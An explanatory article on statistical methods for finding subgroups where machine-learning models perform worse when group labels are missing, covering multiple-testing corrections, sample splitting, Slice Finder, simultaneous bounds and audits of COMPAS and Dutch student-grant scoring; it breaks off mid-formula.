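# Detecting subgroup performance differences in models when group labels are unavailable

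## The problem: unknown groups, missing labels and chance findings

A machine-learning model can have a high average score and still fail badly on one group of people or one kind of input. Suppose a model classifies 9,420 of 10,000 medical scans correctly, an accuracy of 94.2%. Of these scans, 500 come from an older type of scanner, and the model classifies only 300 of those correctly. Its accuracy is then 60% on scans from the older scanner and 96% on the other 9,500. If accuracy on the older scanner's scans fell to 50%, overall accuracy would drop by only half a percentage point.

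The 500 scans form a subgroup, a subset of the data whose members share some property. Machine-learning papers often call this a slice. The performance gap is the difference between a model's score on a subgroup and its score on the rest of the data, measured on a stated metric. Here the gap is 36 points of accuracy. The metric has to be stated because a model can be equally accurate on two groups while its errors are mostly false alarms in one and mostly missed cases in the other.

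A group label is a recorded value that assigns an example to a subgroup. If the data had a column for the type of scanner, an auditor would find this gap quickly. Without that column, the auditor has 580 errors among 10,000 scans and no obvious way to group them.

### Three ways to lack a label

Sometimes the auditor knows which groups to compare but has no record of who belongs to each. Lending in the United States is the standard example. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) describes credit card and car loan companies that had to show they did not discriminate by race but could not ask applicants their race. The usual remedy is a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the missing label, such as a surname or an address. The auditor then only has to estimate the size of the gap between these groups, and the difficulty is the error that guessing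 the labels adds to the estimate.

Other datasets have many columns, and nobody knows which combination of them matters. A model may do well for women and for people over 60, but badly for women over 60. If a subgroup can either fix an attribute or leave it open, ten attributes with four possible values each give 5<sup>10</sup> − 1, or about 9.8 million, subgroups. Most of them contain few people or none. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) point out in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that in the Adult income dataset, a common benchmark, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many groups defined by race and ten-year age band have only one.

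Sometimes the property behind the errors also has no column in the data because nobody thought of it as a group, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a drain. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term "hidden stratifications" for such unrecognised subsets. Auditors usually start looking for them with embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input, and similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that proposes subgroups with high error without using group labels, often by clustering embeddings and picking out the clusters where errors are concentrated. The subgroups it proposes are unnamed, so someone still has to work out what the cases in each one have in common.

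### Why nobody recorded the label

Bissoto and colleagues note that assembling a medical dataset takes time and staff, and that privacy concerns limit what its curators collect, which partly explains why group labels are missing. They cite a review of AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 4% of devices came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% with results by age group and fewer than 1% with socioeconomic data. These figures cover only what manufacturers reported, and some manufacturers may hold labels they did not publish.

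The law is another reason group labels are missing. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions, or data on health and sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest that has its own basis in law. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that age and gender are not on the list. A European auditor can therefore often compare men with women but not ethnic groups.

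The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI systems, contains an exception for detecting bias, and legislators widened it in July 2026. Before that, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, it covered only the providers (developers) of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now in force, replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems and those that develop or deploy other AI systems and models. All of them may process sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only under six conditions:

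- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures, such as pseudonymisation, protect the data and limit their re-use;
- only authorised people have access, under strict controls;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends;
- the organisation's records explain why the processing was necessary.

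So by late 2026 the permission is in place, but little requires anyone to use it. The duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, and the extension to other organisations creates no obligation to look for bias. The permission also does not supply missing labels, so an organisation that never asked people about their ethnicity still has to do so. On a plain reading, the ban on access by other parties makes outside audits difficult. And a method that finds bias well enough without labels could weaken the case for using the exception, because the first condition depends on whether other data would suffice.

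The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of its Regulation B, forbids US lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. There are exceptions for monitoring home loans, for some small-business lending and for lenders' voluntary tests of their own compliance. Race data therefore exist for many mortgages but are mostly missing for credit cards and car loans. Lenders are also under less pressure to measure the gap than when Chen and colleagues wrote. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed from Regulation B liability for "disparate impact", where a neutral policy falls harder on one group. It is unclear whether the courts will accept that reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA).

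### How chance produces gaps

An auditor without labels has to examine many candidates, which are subgroups or internal features of the model that might have a performance gap. For each candidate, the auditor can compute a p-value, the probability that a candidate with no true gap would by chance show a gap at least as large as the one observed. Testing at the 5% level means reporting every candidate whose p-value is 0.05 or less.

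The test then gives each harmless candidate a 5% chance of ending up in the report, so among 1,000 harmless candidates the auditor should expect about 50 false discoveries. Even if 10 of the 1,000 candidates have a true gap and the test detects 80% of those, the report will contain about 8 real findings and 49 or 50 false ones, so roughly 86% of the findings will be false.

Small groups make this worse because their scores vary more by chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of 50 groups, and the auditor has 100 cases from each. The standard deviation of a single group's observed accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Most groups will score between 84% and 96%, but the worst of the 50 will typically score about 83% by chance alone. With the same true accuracy, the worst group would score about 88% if there were 1,000 cases per group, and about 76% if there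 were 25.

An auditor who tested that bottom group as if it were the only one would be misled. If the true error rate is 10%, the probability of 17 or more errors in 100 cases is about 2%, so the result looks significant. But with 50 groups, there is a 65% chance that at least one does this badly.

Economists and statisticians call the general effect the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that when an experiment compares several treatments, the highest estimate tends to exceed that treatment's true value. An audit instead selects the group with the lowest estimated performance, so that estimate tends to be too low.

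Summary measures of unfairness have the same problem. Lum and colleagues examined several common ones, including the difference between the best and worst group and the largest deviation from the average, and showed that they overstate the true differences, most of all when some groups are small. They derived that the observed variance of the groups' scores equals, on average, the true variance plus the mean sampling variance of those scores. In the example of 50 identical groups, the true variance is zero, but the observed scores would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. On the Adult data, the usual measures indicated statistically significant differences between groups, but the differences were no longer significant after Lum and colleagues applied a corrected estimator.

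### Two error rates and two corrections

Statisticians limit false discoveries by controlling one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability that an audit makes at least one false discovery. With 5 independent harmless candidates, each tested at the 5% level, this probability is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false discoveries among the candidates that an audit reports. If R is the number of candidates reported and V is the number of those that are harmless, the rate is the average of V / max(R, 1) over repeated audits. The maximum makes the share zero when an audit reports nothing.

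Keeping the family-wise error rate below 5% also keeps the false discovery rate below 5%, but the reverse does not generally hold. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that the two rates are equal when every candidate is harmless. In that case every reported candidate is a false discovery, so the share of false discoveries is 1 if the auditor reports anything and 0 otherwise.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate. The auditor divides the chosen level, here 0.05, by the number of candidates, m, and reports only candidates whose p-values are at or below that threshold. The chance of at least one false discovery cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is at most m × (0.05 / m) = 0.05. This bound holds even when the candidates overlap.

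The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05 / m. The largest k that passes sets the cut-off, and the auditor reports that candidate and every candidate with a smaller p-value. Here are both methods on five p-values:

| Candidate | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
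|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 (passes) | 0.01 (passes) |
| B | 0.021 | 0.01 (fails) | 0.02 (fails) |
| C | 0.028 | 0.01 (fails) | 0.03 (passes) |
| D | 0.045 | 0.01 (fails) | 0.04 (fails) |
| E | 0.300 | 0.01 (fails) | 0.05 (fails) |

Without any correction, the auditor would report A, B, C and D. Bonferroni leaves only A. Benjamini-Hochberg gives A, B and C, because C is the last candidate to meet its threshold and B is included with it despite missing its own. The thresholds are based on expected errors. With a cut-off of 0.03, five harmless candidates would produce 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 false discoveries on average, which is 5% of the three reported. The 5% is an average over many audits, so in any single list of three, one or even all of the discoveries could be false.

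*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves that the procedure works for subgroup audits when the groups are disjoint, which makes their p-values independent. An audit of overlapping groups, such as women and women over 60, needs a further argument before it can rely on the same guarantee.

Which error rate to control depends on what happens after a candidate group is reported. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) settle for controlling the false discovery rate when flagging groups, because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of good performance. That seems right when a developer will investigate each flag before acting on it. Their argument is less convincing when a single flag could lead directly to a public accusation, so the stricter rate is safer in that case.

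Correcting for the number of groups tested makes real gaps harder to detect. Suppose an auditor tests a group of 100 cases, and the model is known to be 90% accurate elsewhere. In a single one-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor reports the group if its observed accuracy is 84% or lower. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 candidate groups lowers the level to 0.00005 and the accuracy threshold to 76%. If the group's true accuracy is 80%, a serious gap, the single test would detect it 87% of the time and the corrected test only about 19% of the time.

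An audit that finds no significant differences is therefore weak evidence that small groups are fine. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group without a significant result as unresolved, and publishing the group's size, its raw gap, a confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. For groups too small to test, it suggests other evidence, such as which features the decision procedure uses and how the organisation applies it in practice.

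### Testing a group on the data that suggested it

Both corrections assume that the auditor listed the candidate groups before looking at the errors. That was true in the 50-group example, so Bonferroni works there. The worst group's p-value of 0.02 is far above the threshold of 0.001. A slice discovery method breaks the assumption because it uses the model's errors to draw its group boundaries. Nobody can count the groups it might have drawn, so the auditor has no value of m by which to divide the significance level.

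An algorithm free to draw any boundary could enclose 20 misclassified scans and nothing else, producing a "group" with 0% accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the chance that 20 scans chosen in advance would all be misclassified is 0.1<sup>20</sup>, a p-value small enough to remain significant after the usual corrections for multiple testing. Yet the scans may have nothing in common except that the model misclassified them. The p-value is valid only for a group chosen without reference to the model's errors, and the algorithm chose this group because of them.

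The remedy is sample splitting. The auditor divides the data at random, searches one part for subgroups, and fixes the rule that defines each one. The auditor then applies these rules to the held-out data, which are used only for this test. Errors in the held-out data did not influence the choice of subgroups, so a subgroup with no real performance gap again has a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the 50-group example, the group that scored 83% in the search has an expected score of 90% on fresh cases.

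Holstege and colleagues tested this by simulation. They generated 1,000 artificial observations in five clusters with the same expected score, ran a clustering algorithm that looks for groups with unusual scores, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The resulting clusters differed substantially on the data used to form them, but the differences disappeared on data held back from the clustering. Testing several clusters on the held-out data still produced false alarms well over 5% of the time until the researchers added a Bonferroni correction. When they built real differences into the data, the split and the correction each made those differences somewhat harder to detect.

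Holding out data leaves fewer cases for the search, but the auditor then needs to correct only for the candidates tested on the held-out data. If a search through 1,000 candidates selects the five most suspicious, the final test needs a significance threshold of 0.01, whereas correcting for the whole search would require 0.00005. With a large dataset, the less strict threshold can more than make up for the cases used in the search.

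Testing on held-out cases protects against chance findings only if the search did not use those cases. If the auditor tunes the search by checking results on them, or searches again after a disappointing test and reuses them, they become part of the search. The rule that defines a group must also apply to new cases; Holstege and colleagues, for example, assign each new case to the cluster with the nearest centre. In medical data, when one patient contributes several X-rays, a random split by image can put the same patient on both sides, and a quirk of that patient can look like a confirmed finding. Splitting by patient avoids this.

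## Census income and recidivism scores: testing many combinations of recorded attributes

An auditor who has columns for age, sex, education and occupation can form candidate subgroups by combining their values. The labels exist, but nobody knows which combination picks out the people for whom the model fails. Each candidate has a readable definition, and the auditor could in principle list them all before looking at any errors. But the list is far too long to check by hand, so the auditor needs a search procedure and a way to tell which of its results are more than chance.

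### Searching the Census Income data

*Slice Finder* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that automates this search. Its main example uses the Census Income data, also called the Adult dataset, which has about 30,000 people and 15 attributes. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year.

Slice Finder measures performance by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the model gives probability q to the true answer, the loss for that person is −ln q. A perfect prediction has a loss of 0 and a 50% guess has a loss of 0.693. The forest's average loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men and 0.21 for women.

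The tool then converts each gap into an effect size:

φ = √2 × (L<sub>S</sub> − L<sub>R</sub>) / √(σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>R</sub>²)

Here L<sub>S</sub> is the average loss in the slice, L<sub>R</sub> is the average loss in the rest of the data, and the two σ are the standard deviations of the individual losses. The formula expresses the gap as a multiple of the typical spread in loss between people. For men the gap is 0.20 and φ is 0.47, which implies a spread of about 0.43. White local-government employees had an average loss of 0.43, slightly higher than men's, but their φ was only 0.19. Their comparison group includes most of the men, so it also has a fairly high average loss.

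By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Chung and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4. They need a threshold because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a dataset this large. With 10,000 people in each of the two groups being compared, an effect size of 0.03 is enough to reach significance.

The search itself, which they call lattice search, runs as follows:

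1. Divide numeric attributes into ranges, and pool the rare values of attributes that have very many values.
2. Put every slice defined by a single value, such as Sex = Male, into a queue with the largest first.
3. Take the slice at the head of the queue. If its effect size is at least 0.4, add it to the findings.
4. If it falls short, add one more attribute value in every possible way and put the resulting smaller slices into the queue. Leave out any that lie wholly inside an existing finding.
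5. Stop when the list of findings is long enough or the queue is empty.

These were the ten largest findings on the Census data:

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Sex = Male | 20,380 | 0.47 |
| Marital status = Married, civilian spouse | 14,065 | 0.92 |
| Relationship = Husband | 12,463 | 0.84 |
| Capital gain = 0, Occupation = Executive or managerial | 3,453 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain = 0, Hours per week = 50 | 2,333 | 0.47 |
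| Relationship = Wife | 1,406 | 0.63 |
| Capital gain = 0, Education = Masters | 1,368 | 0.47 |
| Capital gain = 0, Education number = 14 | 1,368 | 0.47 |
| Capital gain = 0, Hours per week = 60 | 1,225 | 0.48 |
| Work class = Self-employed, incorporated | 1,074 | 0.41 |

The slice definitions are easy to read, but the list still needs interpretation. The two slices of 1,368 people almost certainly contain the same people, because the dataset stores education both as a name and as a number. Sex = Male comes first because it is the largest slice, but the slice of wives has a larger effect size. That suggests the model performs worse on married people, and that much of the gap for men exists because so many of the men in the data are husbands. The search could not have confirmed this or ruled it out, because step 4 stops it from subdividing men once it has reported them as a slice.

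A high loss also does not show that the model treats a group badly. Chung and colleagues note that several of the slices contain people likely to earn more, such as managers and those who work long hours. The loss may be high because incomes in these groups fall on both sides of $50,000, which makes them harder for any model to predict.

### The decision-tree alternative

Slice Finder can also train a decision tree to separate the model's mistakes from its correct predictions. The tree repeatedly splits the data at whichever attribute value best separates the two. The slices are the final groups, or larger groups higher in the tree that still exceed the effect-size threshold.

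A tree finds groups in which errors are more concentrated, but it divides the data into parts that never overlap. If the model performs poorly on both women and people over 60, the tree can report at most one of these groups in full. Its choice of splits is also unstable. When Chung and colleagues reran both methods on random samples of the Census data, lattice search recovered more than half of its original top ten groups from a 10% sample, while the tree recovered none of its own from any sample smaller than the full data.

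The tree did better than lattice search where the search's ranges were too rigid. In a set of 984 credit card transactions, half of them fraudulent, all the attributes were numeric, and lattice search divided them into ranges such as tenths. Its three largest slices held 99 transactions each, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 0.57. The tree chose its own cut-offs and found a slice of 568 transactions with an effect size of 0.82. As a baseline, Chung and colleagues clustered similar cases, which gave groups with an average effect size near zero.

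### An error budget for a search of unknown length

For each slice above the threshold, Slice Finder runs a one-sided t-test of whether the loss is higher in the slice than in the rest of the data. Chung and colleagues decided against the Bonferroni correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure because both require the number of tests in advance, which is unknown when the search stops after ten findings. They also considered both too conservative when the number of tests is large.

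They used alpha-investing instead. *Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) proposed this method for hypotheses that arrive one after another. The auditor starts with a budget, for example 0.05, and risks part of it on each test. A test at level a that finds nothing reduces the budget by a / (1 − a), while a discovery increases it by a fixed amount, for example another 0.05. Testing can continue while any budget remains.

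The five p-values from the earlier comparison of corrections, 0.004, 0.021, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.300, can illustrate this. Bonferroni kept only the first, and Benjamini-Hochberg kept the first three. Suppose the auditor stakes half of the remaining budget on each test and happens to test the candidates in that order. The first test has a level of 0.024, so the candidate passes and the budget rises to 0.10. The next three levels are 0.048, 0.070 and 0.091, and those candidates also pass, so the auditor reports four of the five.

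In the opposite order, the test with a p-value of 0.300 fails and halves the budget. The next test has a p-value of 0.045 and fails because its level is 0.012. The levels keep shrinking, and by the time the auditor reaches the candidate with a p-value of 0.004, the level is below 0.002, so the auditor reports nothing. Alpha-investing therefore works better when the auditor can guess in advance where the problems are, and it can be weaker than Bonferroni when the auditor guesses badly.

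The guarantee is also weaker than control of the false discovery rate, as Foster and Stine acknowledge. Alpha-investing controls the marginal false discovery rate, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. Suppose half of all audits each report 38 findings, all true, and the other half each report 2 findings, both false. Audits then average 1 false finding and 20 findings in total, so the marginal rate is 5%. But the false discovery rate, which is the average share of an audit's findings that are false, is 50%.

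Chung and colleagues write the marginal rate as E(V) / E(R), with V and R as defined earlier. When every candidate is harmless, V equals R, so the ratio is 1 no matter how careful the auditor is. The formal definition avoids this by adding a positive constant to the denominator.

The order of testing is a more serious problem. In the 2018 description, Slice Finder tests the slices with the highest t-scores first, a policy called "best foot forward". The guarantee holds when each test's level depends on the results of earlier tests, but not when the auditor sorts the candidates using the same data that produce the p-values. Among 1,000 independent harmless candidates, the smallest p-value will almost certainly be below 0.024. An auditor who tests that candidate first makes a false discovery and gets a larger budget for the next test. Sorting by slice size would avoid the problem, because slice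 size does not depend on the model's errors.

All ten of Slice Finder's findings on the Census data would have survived a stricter correction. The weakest has 1,074 members and an effect size of 0.41, which implies a t-score above 9 whatever the spread of losses inside and outside the slice. If each of the 15 attributes had ten values, there would be 11<sup>15</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, possible slices. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would require a score of about 8.5, and the search examined only a tiny fraction of them. An auditor who does not know how many tests a search will run can often correct for the number of possible slices instead.

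Bonferroni's false discovery rate is no higher than Benjamini-Hochberg's. At the same level α, every candidate that passes Bonferroni also passes Benjamini-Hochberg. If m<sub>0</sub> of m independent candidates are harmless and their p-values are exact, Benjamini-Hochberg has a false discovery rate of α × m<sub>0</sub> / m, which Bonferroni's cannot exceed. If Bonferroni appeared to have the higher rate in an experiment, the likely cause would be noise or a doubtful rule for deciding which slices are truly problematic.

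Corrections matter much more for small slices. In the credit card data, many slices with very few members exceeded the effect-size threshold. Those that also passed the significance test had 7.86 members on average, and those that failed had 8.36. With eight members, an effect size of 0.4 corresponds to a t-score of about 1.1, and chance alone produces a higher t-score more than one time in ten.

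### Bounding the disparity of every group at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, by Cherian and Candès, starts from a collection of groups and provides a guarantee for all of them together. The auditor needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes on held-out data. For a group G, the disparity is

ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ

where L is the score of one case on the chosen metric, E[L | G] is its average in the group, and θ is a target. To audit false alarms, L is 1 if the model predicts the event and 0 otherwise, the groups contain only people for whom the event did not happen, and θ is the false positive rate of the whole population.

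This disparity differs from the performance gap, which compares a group with everyone else. If the target is the population average and the group makes up a share s of the population, the disparity is (1 − s) times the gap. The two are nearly equal for a small group, but for a group that makes up half the population, the disparity is half the gap.

To find out how far the estimates could be wrong, Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by resampling the data. The auditor draws n cases with replacement from the original n, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every group's disparity. The auditor then records the largest scaled amount by which any group's new value exceeds its original one. After several hundred repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima sets the margin to subtract from each original estimate.

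The results are lower bounds on the true disparities. In large samples, all the bounds hold at once in about 95% of audits, because they allow for the largest error in any group. Upper bounds work the same way. The method also takes into account the overlap between groups. For example, estimates for women and for women over 60 tend to err together because the groups share many members. A Bonferroni correction ignores this overlap and allows for the worst case.

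The scaling keeps very small groups, whose estimates vary widely, from dominating the maximum. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval, for groups above a chosen share of the data, which they set at 1%. Below that share, halving the group's size quadruples the margin.

The collection of groups can even be infinite if it has a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of flexibility defined as the largest number of points that the collection can divide in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2. An interval can contain both of any two points, either one alone, or neither, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Rectangles also have a finite VC dimension, but groups with completely free boundaries do not, because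 they can enclose any set of errors and nothing else.

In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès tested a model that outputs a range of values meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The inputs run from 0 to 5, and they checked all 1,275 input intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. They could state with 95% confidence that the model's ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2.

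The guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. In one simulation, bounds that should have all held at once in 90% of audits did so in only 81% to 84% when the data had 100 or 200 cases, and in 88% to 91% when it had 800 or 1,600.

### Certifying a group and flagging one

An auditor can use this framework to certify that a group is safe or to flag it as harmed. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points. To certify a group, the auditor presumes that its disparity exceeds 5 points and must use the data to rule this out. To flag a group, the auditor presumes that its disparity is 5 points or less and must use the data to rule that out. If a group has an estimated disparity of 3 points and an interval from −1 to 7, the auditor can neither certify nor flag it.

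Certificates control the family-wise error rate, while flags control only the false discovery rate. Cherian and Candès issue flags by calculating a bootstrap p-value for each group and applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

They also prove that the procedure remains valid for overlapping groups when the metric has only two values, such as right or wrong, because the dependence between the groups' p-values is then harmless. The proof assumes a known target and groups that are not vanishingly small, but simulations on Californian income data suggest that the procedure tolerates some violations of these assumptions. With a limit of 10%, the actual false discovery rate stayed below 5%, including in tests that broke the assumptions.

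The method often fails to certify groups that qualify. In one simulation with a 10% error level, it certified 41% of qualifying groups with 400 total cases and 71% with 1,600. An auditor therefore can't infer harm from a missing certificate or safety from a missing flag.

### Auditing recidivism scores

Cherian and Candès applied both methods to COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published the scores of several thousand defendants and whether each reoffended within two years. It reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Cherian and Candès counted scores of 5 and above as high risk.

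Their audit covered 6,781 people and every group formed by race, sex and age band. There were 48 such groups according to the main text and 58 according to a figure caption. The audit flagged a group if its false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, with the false discovery rate held at 10%. It flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Among Black defendants, it flagged mainly the younger groups. An audit by race alone would have missed the role of age and the high false positive rates among young defendants of other races.

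The results changed with the metric. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had defended the tool by its positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified at 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. They then looked for groups whose value was at least 5 points below average and flagged three: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each of these groups contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single problem.

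### Replacing the bootstrap with reweighting

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* keeps the same definition of disparity but replaces the resampling. To test whether a group's disparity could be zero, the auditor finds the set of case weights closest to equal that makes the weighted disparity exactly zero. The farther these weights are from equal, the stronger the evidence against zero disparity. The distance from equal weights, measured as −2 times the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, so the auditor can look up the p-value.

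The paper's methods can be more accurate than the simpler, unscaled form of the bootstrap, and one version is much faster. For two groups and 2,000 cases, confidence regions meant to contain the true disparities 95% of the time did so 94.8% of the time with empirical likelihood and 90.0% with the bootstrap. A simulation with ten groups and 4,000 cases took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with empirical likelihood, and about 2 seconds with a variant whose measure of distance between weights allows a direct solution. That variant needs more data when there are many groups. With ten groups and 2,000 cases, its regions contained the true disparities only 91.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the bootstrap.

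The method covers only finite lists of groups, and its proof for flagging covers only disjoint groups. It also uses "certified" more loosely than Cherian and Candès, who put the burden of proving fairness on the auditor. The paper's algorithm certifies a model as fair whenever the test fails to find a significant disparity, so a certificate is easier to obtain when the auditor has less data.

The paper's own audit of COMPAS used a tolerance of 1 point. It flagged women under 25 and white defendants over 45 as having below-average positive predictive value. Any group that is 5 points below average is also 1 point below it, so with the same data, list of groups and error level, this audit should have flagged all three groups that Cherian and Candès found, but it did not flag women as a whole. One likely reason is that the two teams selected different people. To compare Black and white defendants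 labelled high risk, one team used 2,525 cases and the other used 2,174. A statistical guarantee covers chance variation between samples, but not differences in how teams choose which people to include.

### How many cases it takes to see a gap

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. To compare two groups with true accuracies p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

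n = (z<sub>a</sub> + z<sub>b</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

where z<sub>a</sub> depends on the significance level and z<sub>b</sub> on the power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z<sub>a</sub> is 1.96, and for 80% power z<sub>b</sub> is 0.84. For accuracies of 90% and 85%, the term in square brackets is 0.2175, and dividing it by 0.05² gives 87. The auditor needs 2.80² × 87, or about 680 cases per group.

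With a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, the significance level falls to 0.0005 and z<sub>a</sub> rises to 3.48. Each group then needs 4.32² × 87, or about 1,620 cases. An auditor who collected 680 cases per group and then tested 100 groups would have only a 25% chance of detecting a five-point gap in any given group.

If one group is so large that its accuracy of 90% is known almost exactly, the other group needs about 320 cases for a single test and 720 after the correction. This is closer to the usual audit, which compares a small group with the rest of the data.

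The required group size grows slowly with the number of tests. When both groups are the same size, each needs 680 members for a single test and about 3,450 for a million. Halving the gap to 2.5 points raises the single-test requirement to about 2,500. The main obstacle to auditing small groups is their size, which no choice of correction removes.

Solving the same formula for the gap gives the minimum detectable gap. The table shows how far below 90% a group's accuracy must be for a test to detect the difference 80% of the time, when both groups have the same number of cases.

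| Cases per group | One test | 100 tests, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.7 points | 24.3 points |
| 500 | 5.9 points | 9.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 6.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |

If an audit flags nothing among groups of 100, some of them may therefore still have an accuracy of 75%. A test of a single pair of groups of that size, with accuracies of 90% and 85%, would miss the difference about 81% of the time, and a rule that certifies every non-significant result would issue a certificate each of those times.

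In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) show the effect in simulated patient data, where they controlled how the gaps arose. They audited models for 16 diseases across 15 attributes, including income and food security. They compared groups on the rate of detected cases and the rate of false alarms, and used the larger of the two differences as their measure. The rate of detected cases depends only on people who have the disease, so the relevant sample size is the number of sick patients in the smallest group, which is often tiny.

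The gap between racial groups averaged 0.27 and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap by food security was smaller, at 0.19, but significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine sick patients, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. The gap between age groups averaged 0.11 and was never significant, but the minimum detectable gap was 0.33. Roy and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the audit whether the model is fair across ages or the data are too few to show otherwise.

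For combinations of race and insurance, the minimum detectable gap was 1.02. The measure cannot exceed 1, so by this formula no gap could be detected. But the formula is only a rough guide. The gap by neighbourhood deprivation averaged 0.54, below the formula's minimum of 0.67, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases.

### How the auditor fixed the list of groups

These guarantees also depend on where the list of groups came from. In *FreaAI*, Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021) searched the same Census data with a tool that picks its own ranges for numeric attributes. Their model was 85% accurate on 14,653 test records. The tool found that accuracy was about 80% for people aged 33 to 64, and about 67% for people in one employment category who worked 40 to 43 hours a week.

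FreaAI tests each slice by calculating the probability that the same number of records, drawn at random, would contain as many errors. But the tool chose the limits 33 and 64 because accuracy between them was low, so this probability understates how often chance alone would produce such a slice. Whole-year ages from 17 to 90 allow 2,775 ranges, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them requires a shortfall of about 4.1 standard errors. If the range held 2,000 people, a drop from 85% to 80% would be more than six standard errors, so the finding about age would probably remain significant. The narrower slice is harder to judge, because the tool could choose both the attributes and their limits.

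The simultaneous bounds of Cherian and Candès let the auditor pick any group after looking at the data, as long as it belongs to a collection declared at the start, such as all age ranges. This flexibility makes the margin wider. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, used for flagging, needs a finite list of groups, so they suggest splitting the data, growing a decision tree on one part and testing the groups it defines on the other.

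Smaller decisions can also undermine the list, such as dropping unpromising attributes before counting the tests. Moving an age boundary from 60 to 63 after seeing where the errors are also undermines it, because the boundary becomes part of the search. Cutting age into ten groups of equal size is harmless because it uses only people's ages.

Even a carefully chosen list can only contain groups that the recorded columns can describe. If the model fails for people who share a property that no column records, those people may be spread so thinly across many of the listed groups that each group's score hardly changes.

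## Dutch student grants: clusters checked against national statistics

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, scored students to decide whose grants to check for fraud. The score depended on each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. DUO's data had no column for migration background, so a search through combinations of its columns could not have returned "students with a non-European background". But the three attributes were related to background, and DUO was much more likely to check students whose families came from outside Europe.

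Holstege and colleagues used this case to test whether clustering can find a disadvantaged group when the data has no column for group membership. They could check the clusters because Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had supplied totals on the origins of grant recipients.

### How DUO chose students to check

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, an article on a Dutch university's news site. Some students collect the larger grant while still living with their parents. To find them, DUO gave every recipient a score between 0 and 180:

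score = R<sub>1</sub> × (R<sub>2</sub> + R<sub>3</sub>)

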